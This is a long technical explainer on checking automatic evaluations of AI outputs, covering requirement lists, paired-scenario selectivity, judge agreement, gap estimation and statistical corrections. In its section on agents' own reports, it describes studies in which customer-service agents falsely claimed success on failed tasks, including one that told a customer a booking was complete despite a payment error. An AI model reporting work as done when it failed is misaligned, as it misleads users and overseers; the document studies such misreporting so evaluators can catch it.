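*Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines what makes a list of requirements sound for checking personalised answers, which should respect a user's likes and dislikes. A requirement is *necessary* if every acceptable answer meets it, and including an unnecessary one can make the check reject good answers. The deleted *DevIntent* rule about reversing strings without letters would be unnecessary in this sense. A list is *sufficient* if every answer that meets all its requirements is acceptable. An insufficient list lets the check accept bad answers.

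The ConQual-Audit method searches for counterexamples because nobody can write down every acceptable answer. To test one requirement, a language model writes an answer that breaks it but meets all the others. A separate step confirms this, and then a judge decides whether the answer still suits the user and agrees with a reference answer. If it does both, the requirement was unnecessary and the audit drops it.

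To look for missing requirements, the model writes an answer that meets every listed requirement but goes against the user's preference or the reference. If the judge rejects this answer, the model proposes up to three new requirements that would rule it out. If two attempts produce no usable counterexample, the audit leaves the list unchanged, though a counterexample may still exist.

In one case, a user who dislikes physical sports asks for team-building ideas. The first list had four requirements, and the check accepted any answer that met at least half. A proposal for a "Team Sports Day" violated the two requirements about sports but met the other two, so it passed. The audit then found that a good answer could leave out creative collaborations, one of the four requirements. Without that requirement, the sports day met only one of the remaining three and failed.

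A gate would have rejected the sports day with either list. An unnecessary requirement can only make a gate stricter, but it can also make an average more lenient, because a bad answer earns credit for meeting it.

The researchers tested ConQual-Audit on 200 answers, half written with the user's preference in view and half without. It wrongly rejected 15% of the first group and wrongly accepted 28% of the second. To see how much the audit itself contributes, they also applied it to the lists of criteria from two existing evaluators, PREF and ExPerT. On average, the audit removed 1.51 of PREF's 5.11 criteria and added 0.05. PREF accepted every bad answer before the audit and 89% of them afterwards. ExPerT rejected nearly every good answer both before and after the audit.

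Pruning therefore did little to improve lists that lacked the right requirements, and the audit seldom added them. ConQual-Audit's lower error rates are probably due largely to its starting list, which includes a requirement for each relevant preference. The same Qwen3 model wrote, verified and judged the counterexamples, so a blind spot in the model could affect every step.

### Requirements that apply only sometimes

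A requirement that is necessary in one case can be wrong in the next. Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. A model's recommendation to drive may be based on this fact, or on a tendency to favour driving as the cautious option.

A second question tells the two apart. The same person now wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so walking is fine. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, who are not the team behind ConQual-Audit, call the first version *Active*, because the unstated constraint applies, and the second *Removed*. Their *selectivity* score is

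S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model chooses the constrained action (driving) in the Active version and p_R is how often it chooses the same action in the Removed version. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always recommends walking. A model that drives only when the car is needed scores 1.

The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, changing as little as possible between versions. In one pair, the object to be moved changes from a couch to a lamp. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action in each version. Ten models then answered each question seven times. The table shows four of these models and, for comparison, a model that always takes the constrained option.

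| | Constrained action, Active | Constrained action, Removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the constrained option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

On the Active questions alone, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first and GPT-5.4 looks nearly as good as the human raters. When the questions are paired, Opus drops to fourth place, and GPT-5.4 applies constraints that aren't present about three times as often as people do. The human figure is somewhat too favorable because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

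For models with public weights, the researchers could measure how strongly each favoured the word "walk" or "drive". With the car wash 10 metres away, GPT-OSS-120B's average scores correspond to a probability of about 89% for driving. For a coffee shop at the same distance, they correspond to about 29%, which gives a selectivity of 0.60. Qwen3-32B favoured walking so heavily in both cases that its selectivity was close to zero.

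Yet the need to wash the car multiplied Qwen3-32B's odds of driving by about 33, compared with 20 for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-32B started with a much stronger preference for walking. Low selectivity therefore means the constraint rarely changed the decision, but the model may still have taken it into account.

Judges can also apply a constraint where it doesn't belong. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a description of the constraint in the Active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the right answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 answers correctly. A check that covers both versions of a scenario therefore needs separate grading instructions for each.

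### Dividing the work

Huang and colleagues choose a method for each criterion. A program checks arithmetic, file structure and whether parts of the answer contradict each other. For facts from the web, a model compares each claim with the page the agent cites. A model judge, GPT-5.4, then receives the findings from both checks and scores the parts of the result from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5. People write and validate the check but don't have to run it.

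IneqMath's specialised judges divide the work in a similar way, which also makes scores more repeatable. When Huang and colleagues scored the same 50 runs five times, the full check's scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for a judge with one general prompt.

Judges also agree with people more often when they have fewer verdicts to choose from. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement with human markers was about 20 percentage points higher on a yes-or-no scale than on a three-level scale that allowed partial credit. *DRBench Pro* (2026) found a difference in the same direction for three judges on 3,695 verdicts. Part of the improvement is automatic, because merging "partly met" with "not met" removes every disagreement between those two. But a yes-or-no verdict hides the difference between an answer that nearly meets a requirement and one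 that ignores it, so it works best with requirements so narrow that an answer can't partly meet them.

### Evidence from the answer

A judge that has to point to evidence is easier to audit than one that only gives a verdict. ConQual-Audit uses an *entailment* test, in which a model decides whether the requirement follows from the answer, is contradicted by it, or neither. A requirement counts as met only if it follows, and the model must identify the sentences that support it. A prohibition, however, can be met by omission. For example, "The response does not recommend protein powder" counts as met if the answer never mentions protein powder.

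A supporting sentence can still satisfy a requirement in name only. A model told to give a story a happy ending could add the sentence "this story has a happy ending" to a tragedy. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, looked for this by having models write news articles to lists of 39 constraints. A judge checked each article, then checked a summary a quarter as long. If an article meets a constraint only in a stray phrase, the summary will probably omit that phrase.

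When the constraints came from a single existing article, GPT-5 Mini met 89.7% of them in the full text and 48.4% in the summary. Many of these constraints were so specific that the model could almost copy them into its article. The researchers therefore wrote more general constraints based on what two similar articles had in common, and replaced any that a model met without being told about them. GPT-5 Mini met 78.2% of the new constraints in the full text and 46.5% in the summary.

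The drop is an upper estimate of empty compliance, because a summary also leaves out details that the article handled properly, such as a quotation or an opening scene the instructions asked for. The summary test suits requirements about an article's main subject but would be unfair for a required date or name.

Agents' own reports cause more serious mistakes. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, 1,730 of which had failed. In 616 of the failures, the agent's last message claimed it had done the job. Five model judges then read a sample of the runs under several sets of instructions. Given one false claim and one real success, the best judge found the false claim more suspicious only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

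When the judges compared a false claim with a run in which the agent admitted failure, they also gave the honest agent the worse mark in 70% to 82% of pairs. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to improve the judge's instructions. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, grade τ-bench runs whose true results were known, then read the cases it got wrong and rewrite its instructions. The rewritten instructions asked for evidence, such as an order the agent had actually looked up. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the true results on a separate set and tested it on 62 new runs.

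| | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that the judge passed | 9 of 52 (17.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |
| Successful runs that the judge rejected | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of the judge's passes that were wrong | 9 of 11 (82%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

The new rate is only a third lower than the old one, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. The improvement amounts to three runs, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.25). Even with the rewritten instructions, three quarters of the judge's passes were wrong.

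In one of the three runs, the booking tool returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the booking was complete. Comparing the databases would have caught this, so a model judge should add to that comparison rather than replace it.

Outside evidence can change. When Huang and colleagues rechecked the same results after 30 days, the average score had fallen from 69.0% to 61.4%, as prices and other details on the cited pages changed. The lower score is fair if the evaluator wants to know whether the answers are still useful. To check whether they were right when the agent gave them, the evaluator has to save the cited pages at that time.

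### Gate or average

Suppose an answer has to meet ten requirements, and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. The average score across requirements is 95%. A gate, which passes only answers that meet all ten, passes about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰).

If the automatic metric tests only one of the ten requirements, its score is also 95%. The gap is then 35 points if the second-pass check uses a gate and zero if it uses an average, even though the answers and verdicts are the same. The model is no worse at the nine untested requirements than at the one the metric tests. Part of a gap can therefore come from the gate rather than from a particular weakness the metric misses.

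Real failures are rarely independent. If each of ten checks has a 5% failure rate, the gate passes 95% of answers when the same ones fail every check, and 50% when no answer fails more than one. Long lists make gates very strict. At GPT-5 Mini's rate of 78.2% on 39 constraints, fewer than one article in 10,000 would pass if the failures were independent. The judge's wrong rejections also add up, as they did in IneqMath.

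Publishing the pass rate for each requirement shows whether a low score comes from many rare failures or from a common one. In IneqMath, low scores came mostly from one common failure, logical gaps.

A gate is right when every requirement is essential. Accurate flight times, for example, don't make up for charging a customer without her agreement. For lists that mix essential and minor requirements, *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) proposes a weighted average. Each requirement is classed as mandatory, important or optional, and its class determines its weight. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns, multiplied by 10. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, a request with two mandatory requirements, one important and one optional has a total weight of 9. An answer that misses only the optional requirement scores 8.9, and one that misses only a mandatory requirement scores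 6.7.

The hard part is sorting requirements into mandatory and optional. Hao and colleagues' method treats places, times, subjects and actions as mandatory and exclusions as optional. But when someone with a nut allergy asks for a recipe without nuts, the exclusion is the most important requirement. A requirement's weight should reflect the harm that failing it would do, and someone who knows the task has to judge that.

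EverydayBench combines the two approaches. A result passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3 out of 5. At that cutoff, 31.7% of the runs on the main leaderboard passed. A cutoff of 75% would have passed 53.9%, and one of 95% only 7.4%. The order of the systems hardly changed between cutoffs of 75% and 90%, so the ranking depends much less on the choice of cutoff than the pass rate does. Some systems do rank differently by pass rate than by average score. GPT-6 Sol, running in a program called Qwen Code, ranked seventeenth of 19 by average score and eighth by pass rate.

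### Testing the check

An evaluator has to compare a model judge's verdicts with people's before relying on them. Plain agreement can be misleading, because two markers who both say "met" most of the time will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of items. Expected chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa is (0.794 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.59.

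A model judge's agreement with experts means little unless we know how well the experts agree with one another. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, measured both. On 101 tasks, two experts and three model judges marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 agreed with them at 0.605, o4-mini at 0.603, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535.

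The better judges therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. That supports using them to mark large numbers of answers, but agreement with an expert doesn't make a verdict correct. Where two experts disagree, at least one is wrong or the criterion is vague, and a judge that agrees with one must disagree with the other. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge errs toward passing or failing answers.

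Model judges can be stricter than human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with human experts on 89% to 98% of the rubric items the experts considered unmet. They agreed much less often on items the experts considered met, and were stricter overall, probably because they gave less credit for partial fulfilment. An evaluator should therefore measure how often a judge wrongly passes items and how often it wrongly fails them, using the kind of task in question.

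Agreement among several judges can't replace human verdicts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified grading instructions without reference to human verdicts. Five judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. Ready-made tests for judges also contain errors. *RubricEval* (2026) has 3,486 test items, and its official labels matched human verdicts on only 85% of a sample.

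Evaluators can also plant faults, which takes less work because they already know where the faults are. Huang and colleagues altered 472 claims or citations, for example by changing a price. Their full check caught 90.7% of the alterations, and a judge with one general prompt caught 80.7%. But the full check also flagged 11.7% of unaltered claims. The study didn't measure false alarms for the general judge, so it is unclear how much of its 80.7% came from detecting the faults rather than from flagging claims indiscriminately.

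Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that a catch rate can mislead without that comparison. He planted one fault in each of 300 simulated customer-service runs and compared the judge's verdicts on each run with and without the fault. This applies the logic of selectivity to the judge. Some faults, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the clean versions just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

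When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it caught all the faults of those types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. It did much worse at noticing false promises in the reply. It always caught one of the four invented promises Mohammadi used and almost never caught the other three.

A judge that raises no false alarms on 100 clean runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of its flags could then be wrong. To correct an estimated gap for the judge's errors, an evaluator therefore needs enough good answers in the validation set as well as bad ones.

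## Estimating the gap from a sample of checked answers

Evaluators can rarely check every answer, so they estimate the gap from an *audit sample*, the subset of answers that goes through the second-pass check. Each answer in the sample has one verdict from the metric and one from the check, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Metric passes | a | b |
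| Metric fails | c | d |

If the check is right, the *b* answers are false passes and the *c* answers are false fails. With *n* answers in all, the metric's pass rate is (a + b)/n and the check's is (a + c)/n. Subtracting one from the other removes *a*, so

gap = (b − c)/n.

The false-pass share is b/(a + b).

Suppose an evaluator draws 200 of a model's answers at random and has experts check them. The metric and the experts both pass 90 answers, the metric alone passes 50, the experts alone pass 10, and both fail the other 50. The metric's pass rate is then 70% and the experts' is 50%, so the gap is 20 points. Of the 140 answers the metric passes, the experts fail 50, so the false-pass share is 36%.

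A different random sample would have given a somewhat different gap. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. For the gap it is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n. In the example that is √52 ÷ 200, or 3.6 points, so the true gap plausibly lies between 13 and 27 points. The standard error is smaller when the experts check the same answers the metric scored. If they had checked a different 200, it would be 4.8 points, because one set might happen to be easier than the other.

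Halving the standard error requires four times as many checked answers, and reducing it to 2 points would require 650 answers. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 108 hours of expert time, compared with 33 hours for the original 200.

These figures also assume that the answers are independent. A sample of 200 answers might consist of five attempts at each of 40 tasks. If all five attempts at a task always received the same two verdicts, the sample would provide no more information than 40 answers, and the standard error would be 8 points. An evaluator with repeated attempts should therefore calculate the standard error using each task, rather than each answer, as the unit.

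False passes and false fails can also cancel out. If *b* and *c* were both 30, the metric and the experts would have the same pass rate but disagree about 60 of the 200 answers. Such a metric works for estimating the model's average score but not for deciding which answers to send to customers.

### McNemar's test

In 1947 the psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test of whether a gap could be due to chance. It uses only the answers on which the two verdicts disagree. If the metric and the check had the same pass rate in the long run, each disagreement would be equally likely to be a false pass or a false fail, like heads or tails in a fair coin toss. The audit had 60 disagreements, which split 50 to 10. Sixty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly less than once in a million tries.

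For a quick calculation, evaluators use (b − c)²/(b + c), which is 1,600 ÷ 60, or 26.7. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For a small audit, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better. Five disagreements that are all false passes are not enough to reach the 5% level, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16. At least six are needed.

The test is only for differences in pass rate, so it doesn't detect a problem with the metric that produces 30 false passes and 30 false fails, which leave the pass rates equal. In a very large audit, even a gap of half a point can be highly statistically significant. The gap and its standard error are more useful to report than the test result alone.

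### Auditing only the passes

Checking only the answers that passed is enough to measure the false-pass share, but it can overstate the gap. In the example, an evaluator who checked only the 140 passing answers would find 50 bad ones, a false-pass share of 36%, but would miss the 10 good answers among the 60 that the metric rejected. Counting all 60 as bad would put the true pass rate at 45% instead of 50%, and the gap at 25 points instead of 20.

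Checking only the accepted answers always errs toward overstating the gap. SWE-ABS has the same bias because it retests only patches that had passed. Checking some of the rejected answers fixes the problem. If experts check a random 30 of the 60 rejected answers and find 5 good ones, the evaluator can estimate that about 10 of the 60 are good. Without such a check, the 25 points are an upper limit on the gap.

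### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a model judge does the checking instead of experts, its mistakes affect the estimated gap. Two rates describe them. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers is good, the judge's pass rate p is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

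Solving this for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. METR's adjustment by a human baseline is the special case where specificity is 1.

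Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 passes 50% of the audit sample. Then θ is 0.35 ÷ 0.80, or 44%, and the gap is 26 points instead of 20.

The correction has a much larger effect on the false fails than on the false passes. The metric rejected 60 answers, and the judge passed 10 of them. With a specificity of 0.85, the judge would pass 9 of the 60 even if all of them were bad. Applying the formula to these 60 answers alone reduces the number of false fails from 10 to about one. Among the 140 answers that the metric passed, the number of false passes rises only from 50 to about 54. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. This may not be true, since bad answers that the metric misses may also be harder for the judge to catch.

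An imperfect judge can make a model look better or worse than it is. This judge's pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are good, and too low when more than 75% are. If 95% of a model's answers were good, the judge would pass 91%. Such a judge also makes models look more alike than they are. Two models with true rates of 40% and 60% would score 47% and 63%, a difference of 16 points instead of 20.

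People have to mark some answers to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and any uncertainty in those rates carries over to the result. If they mark 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, the corrected 44% has a standard error of 5.2 points by the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. If they had instead marked 200 random answers and ignored the judge, the standard error would have been 3.5 points. The correction becomes worthwhile when the judge marks many more answers than people do. With 2,000 judged answers, for example, the standard error falls to 3.1 points. The correction can also be worthwhile when several evaluations share the same human labels.

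### Weak judges and unequal error rates

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called *Youden's J*. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0. An error of one percentage point in the judge's pass rate becomes 1.25 points after the correction if J is 0.8, and 10 points if J is 0.1.

Sharing human labels among models saves money, but it works only if the judge has the same error rates on each model's answers. For example, suppose two models are both right half the time, and the judge passes 95% of each model's good answers. It rejects 85% of the first model's bad answers but only 65% of the second's, perhaps because the second model writes more persuasively. The judge's pass rates are then 55% and 65%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 50% and 62.5%, which widens the second model's false lead from 10 points to 12.5.

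*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting the verdicts with error rates shared by both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

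Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. This would have given a clear warning in biology, but it is less reliable as reassurance. On the mathematics questions, the same judge had a J of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

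### Adding cheap scores for more answers

An audit uses the metric's scores only for the answers in the sample, although the metric can score thousands more with almost no extra work. *Prediction-powered inference* combines automatic scores on many answers with careful labels on a few. The name dates from 2023, but *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) connects the method to older work on missing data, clinical trials and survey sampling.

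Return to the audit in which experts checked 200 answers and passed 50%. The metric now scores 2,000 further answers by the same model to the same kind of task, and passes 74%. It passed only 70% of the audit sample, so that sample may have been slightly harder than usual. The estimate of the experts' pass rate on all such answers is

50% + λ × (74% − 70%),

where the weight λ determines how far to trust the metric. A weight of 0 ignores the 2,000 new scores. A weight of 1 amounts to taking the metric's 74% and subtracting the 20-point gap found in the audit, which gives 54%.

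| Method | Weight | Estimated pass rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit sample alone | 0 | 50.0% | 3.54 |
| Metric minus the measured gap | 1 | 54.0% | 3.75 |
| Best weight | 0.43 | 51.7% | 3.21 |

With a weight of 1, adding 2,000 scores makes the estimate less precise. The metric and the experts disagree so often that the measured gap is more uncertain than the experts' own pass rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the weight that minimises the error:

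λ = covariance ÷ ((1 + n/N) × metric variance).

Here n is the number of checked answers (200) and N is the number of others (2,000). The covariance of the two verdicts is the share of answers that pass both minus the product of the two pass rates, or 0.45 − 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.10. The variance of the metric is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Since 1 + n/N is 1.1, the best weight is 0.10 ÷ (1.1 × 0.21), or 0.43. A weight of 1 improves on the audit alone only when the best weight is above 0.5.

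A simpler calculation also gives the 51.7%. In the audit, the experts passed 64.3% of the answers that the metric had passed and 16.7% of those it had failed. The metric passed 73.6% of all 2,200 answers, so the estimated expert pass rate for the full set is 0.736 × 64.3% + 0.264 × 16.7% = 51.7%. For pass-or-fail verdicts, using the best weight gives the same result as this calculation. The estimated gap on all 2,200 answers is about 22 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

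A bad metric doesn't bias the estimate, provided the experts checked a random sample of answers. Chen and colleagues show that any weight fixed in advance gives the correct estimate on average, and the choice of weight affects only the precision. If the experts checked only answers that the metric passed, the method would apply the failure rate among those answers to all answers.

### How many labels a metric saves

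The 2,000 extra scores in the example reduce the error as much as 42 more expert checks would, which would take seven hours of expert time. An unlimited number of extra scores would reduce it only as much as 47 more checks. When the metric has scored far more answers than the experts have checked, the share of expert checks it saves is the square of the correlation between the metric's verdicts and the experts'. Here the correlation is 0.44, so that share is 19%.

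A metric that diverges from the careful check therefore saves few labels, so it helps least when the audit matters most. In IneqMath, an extreme case, a solution counts as sound only if its final answer is right, so the published pass rates are enough to calculate the correlation. Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions were sound, so checking final answers would save at most 2.5% of the careful labels. For o3 under the default token limit, 37.0% of answers were right and 21.0% of solutions were sound, so the same check could save up to 45%.

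Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured this saving for machine translation. They used six datasets from WMT, an annual translation competition, each with human scores for 11 to 17 translation systems. For every pair of systems, they calculated the difference between the two systems' scores on each text, once using the human scores and once using the metric. They then squared the correlation between the two sets of differences and averaged the result over all pairs. A value of 0.15 means the metric saves about 15% of the human labels needed to compare two systems.

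| Dataset | Best metric | Labels saved by the best metric | Labels saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

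BLEU, long the standard metric in the field, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. The best metrics are language models trained to predict translation quality, but even they save less than a fifth of the labels. Gao and colleagues also simulated how many labels each metric would save, and the results closely followed the predicted savings, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99.

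These savings are for comparing two systems, which is harder than scoring one. On the English–German data, MetricX and human scores for a single system's translations had an average correlation of 0.54, which suggests a saving of at least 29% for an evaluator who only wants that system's average score.

A metric that ranks systems well doesn't necessarily save many labels. On two of the four measures of agreement, COMET-20 matched the human judges' ranking of the English–German systems better than any other metric, but it came tenth for labels saved. Ranking depends on each system's average score, whereas saving labels requires the metric's scores to track human scores from one text to the next.

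The method is more useful for getting reliable confidence intervals than for reducing the number of human labels needed. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, a model judge, were very narrow but contained the human result about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined GEMBA with human labels contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

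The usual significance test for the combined estimate is unreliable when the audit is very small. In simulations with 20 labels, it found a difference where none existed in up to 12% of trials instead of 5%, largely because it estimates the weight and the variances from so few labels. A permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the sign of randomly chosen differences to see what chance alone would produce, stayed close to 5%.

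An evaluator may also have several cheap scorers at different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a small pilot to measure how closely each scorer follows the expensive check, then calculates how to divide a fixed budget among them. The method relies on the cheapest scorers when the budget is small and adds better ones as the budget grows.

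Combining scores with labels can't correct for a very weak judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and the 95% interval did not include the true value.

### Using one calibration for several models

An evaluator needs fewer labels if one model's audit can be used to interpret the next model's scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a method for doing this and a test of whether it is safe. The method starts with a *calibration*, a curve that converts a cheap judge's score into the expected score from an expensive check. In the simplest version, a higher judge score never converts to a lower final score. The recommended version drops that restriction and also accounts for answer length, because judges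 tend to favour long answers.

They tried it on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous models. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge. GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, stood in for the expensive check. Five configurations answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B, which supplied the answers for the calibration
- the same model run again with a different random seed
- the same model with different instructions
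- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a configuration told to give poor and confusing answers

The calibration can fail on a new model even when the prompts are the same. If the new model writes long, confident answers that the automatic judge scores too highly, a judge score of 0.8 may correspond to a lower score on the careful check than it did before. To test for this, the evaluator runs the careful check on a small sample of the new model's answers and subtracts the scores that the calibration predicts. If the calibration still holds, these differences should average close to zero.

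Three of the four other configurations passed this test. The unhelpful one failed, with real scores that averaged 0.31 below the predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend withholding the score of any model that fails, or recalibrating it with labels for that model's own answers.

An intentionally unhelpful model is easy to catch. The researchers suggest 50 to 200 labels for each new model. If the differences between real and predicted scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, their average has a standard error of 2.8 points with 50 labels and 1.4 points with 200. A bias of two or three points could easily go unnoticed, which would be enough to reverse the order of two close competitors. The test also checks only the average, so a calibration that is too generous on hard prompts and too harsh on easy ones can pass.

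In a separate experiment on programming problems, the calibrated scores had a smaller bias. They were 6.5 points too high when GPT-4o mini judged its own code. This is another reason to be cautious about the τ-bench results in which GPT-5 graded its own runs.

Calibration improved the scores far more than the ranking. The raw judge already ordered 90.9% of configuration pairs correctly, and the recommended calibration raised this to 94.4%. But 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, whereas the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. GPT-5 was the standard throughout, so the experiment shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's scores, but not how well either would predict people's verdicts.

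The advertised saving also excludes the cost of the labels for testing the other four configurations. Having GPT-5 score everything cost $55, about 14 times as much as the $4.05 for the calibrated judge with expensive labels on 5% of the first configuration's answers. Adding 200 labels for each of the other four configurations would raise the $4.05 to about $5.80 and reduce the saving to a factor of nine or ten.

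Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the Rogan–Gladen formula on 9,999 pairs of answers that people had ranked, using a fairly weak judge (J of about 0.41). Their calibration gave confidence intervals nine times narrower, partly because it used the judge's full score and the formula can use only a yes or no. But when the share of positive verdicts differed between the labelled set and the test set, the formula's bias stayed below one point, while the calibration was off by up to 14. So the calibration is more precise when the labelled answers resemble the rest, and the formula is less biased when the share of good answers changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

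### Choosing which answers to check

A simple random sample is the safest choice, because every calculation above works on it without adjustment. The evaluator should draw it before looking at the answers. To compare two models, it is usually best to check their answers to the same tasks. Gao and colleagues calculated that having people score each translation system on different texts would raise the variance of the comparison by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

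Dividing the answers into groups, or *strata*, and sampling at random within each one can make the estimate more precise. A convenient way to divide them is by whether they passed the metric. If 70% of all answers passed, the evaluator can check exactly 140 passes and 60 failures instead of leaving the split to chance, then combine the two results in the proportions 70 to 30. This reduces the standard error from 3.5 points to 3.2, the same gain as prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Dividing the answers by type of task also ensures that the audit covers rare but important cases, such as requests that an agent should refuse.

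The same reasoning applies to the labels used to estimate a judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling about ten good answers and ten bad ones first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, the best set would contain about twice as many bad answers as good ones.

When an audit checks a larger share of the answers that look suspicious, its results need to be weighted to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose a model judge flags 400 of 2,000 answers, and experts check 100 of the flagged answers and 100 of the others. They reject 70 of the flagged answers and 10 of the others. The raw failure rate is 40%, which is far too high because half the sample came from a fifth of the answers. Each flagged answer in the sample represents 4 answers and each unflagged one represents 16, so the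 weighted estimate is 70 × 4 + 10 × 16 = 440 failures, or 22%. Landesberg and Narayan's method allows for uneven sampling in the same way, by dividing each correction by the answer's chance of selection.

With these weights, the standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 2.9 for a simple random sample of 200. The best split would check about 55 flagged answers and 145 unflagged ones, for a standard error of 2.3 points. Unflagged answers fail less often, but there are four times as many of them, so a small error in their failure rate has a large effect on the total.

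Weighting cannot correct for answers that had no chance of being selected. If the experts in this example had checked only flagged answers, they would have missed about 160 of the 440 failures, and they could not have detected this from their results.

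## Measuring how far two rankings of models disagree

An audit of one model estimates how much its score is inflated. Someone choosing among several models also needs to know whether the automatic metric ranks them in the same order as the second-pass check. Researchers use four statistics for this, and two leaderboards can look alike on one and quite different on another.

### Four measures of agreement

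The simplest method compares how the two scores order every pair of models. N models make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so six models make 15. Let C be the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. *Pairwise agreement* is C divided by the total number of pairs. If it is 80%, the model with the higher metric score also does better in the careful check for 80% of pairs, compared with an expected 50% from guessing.

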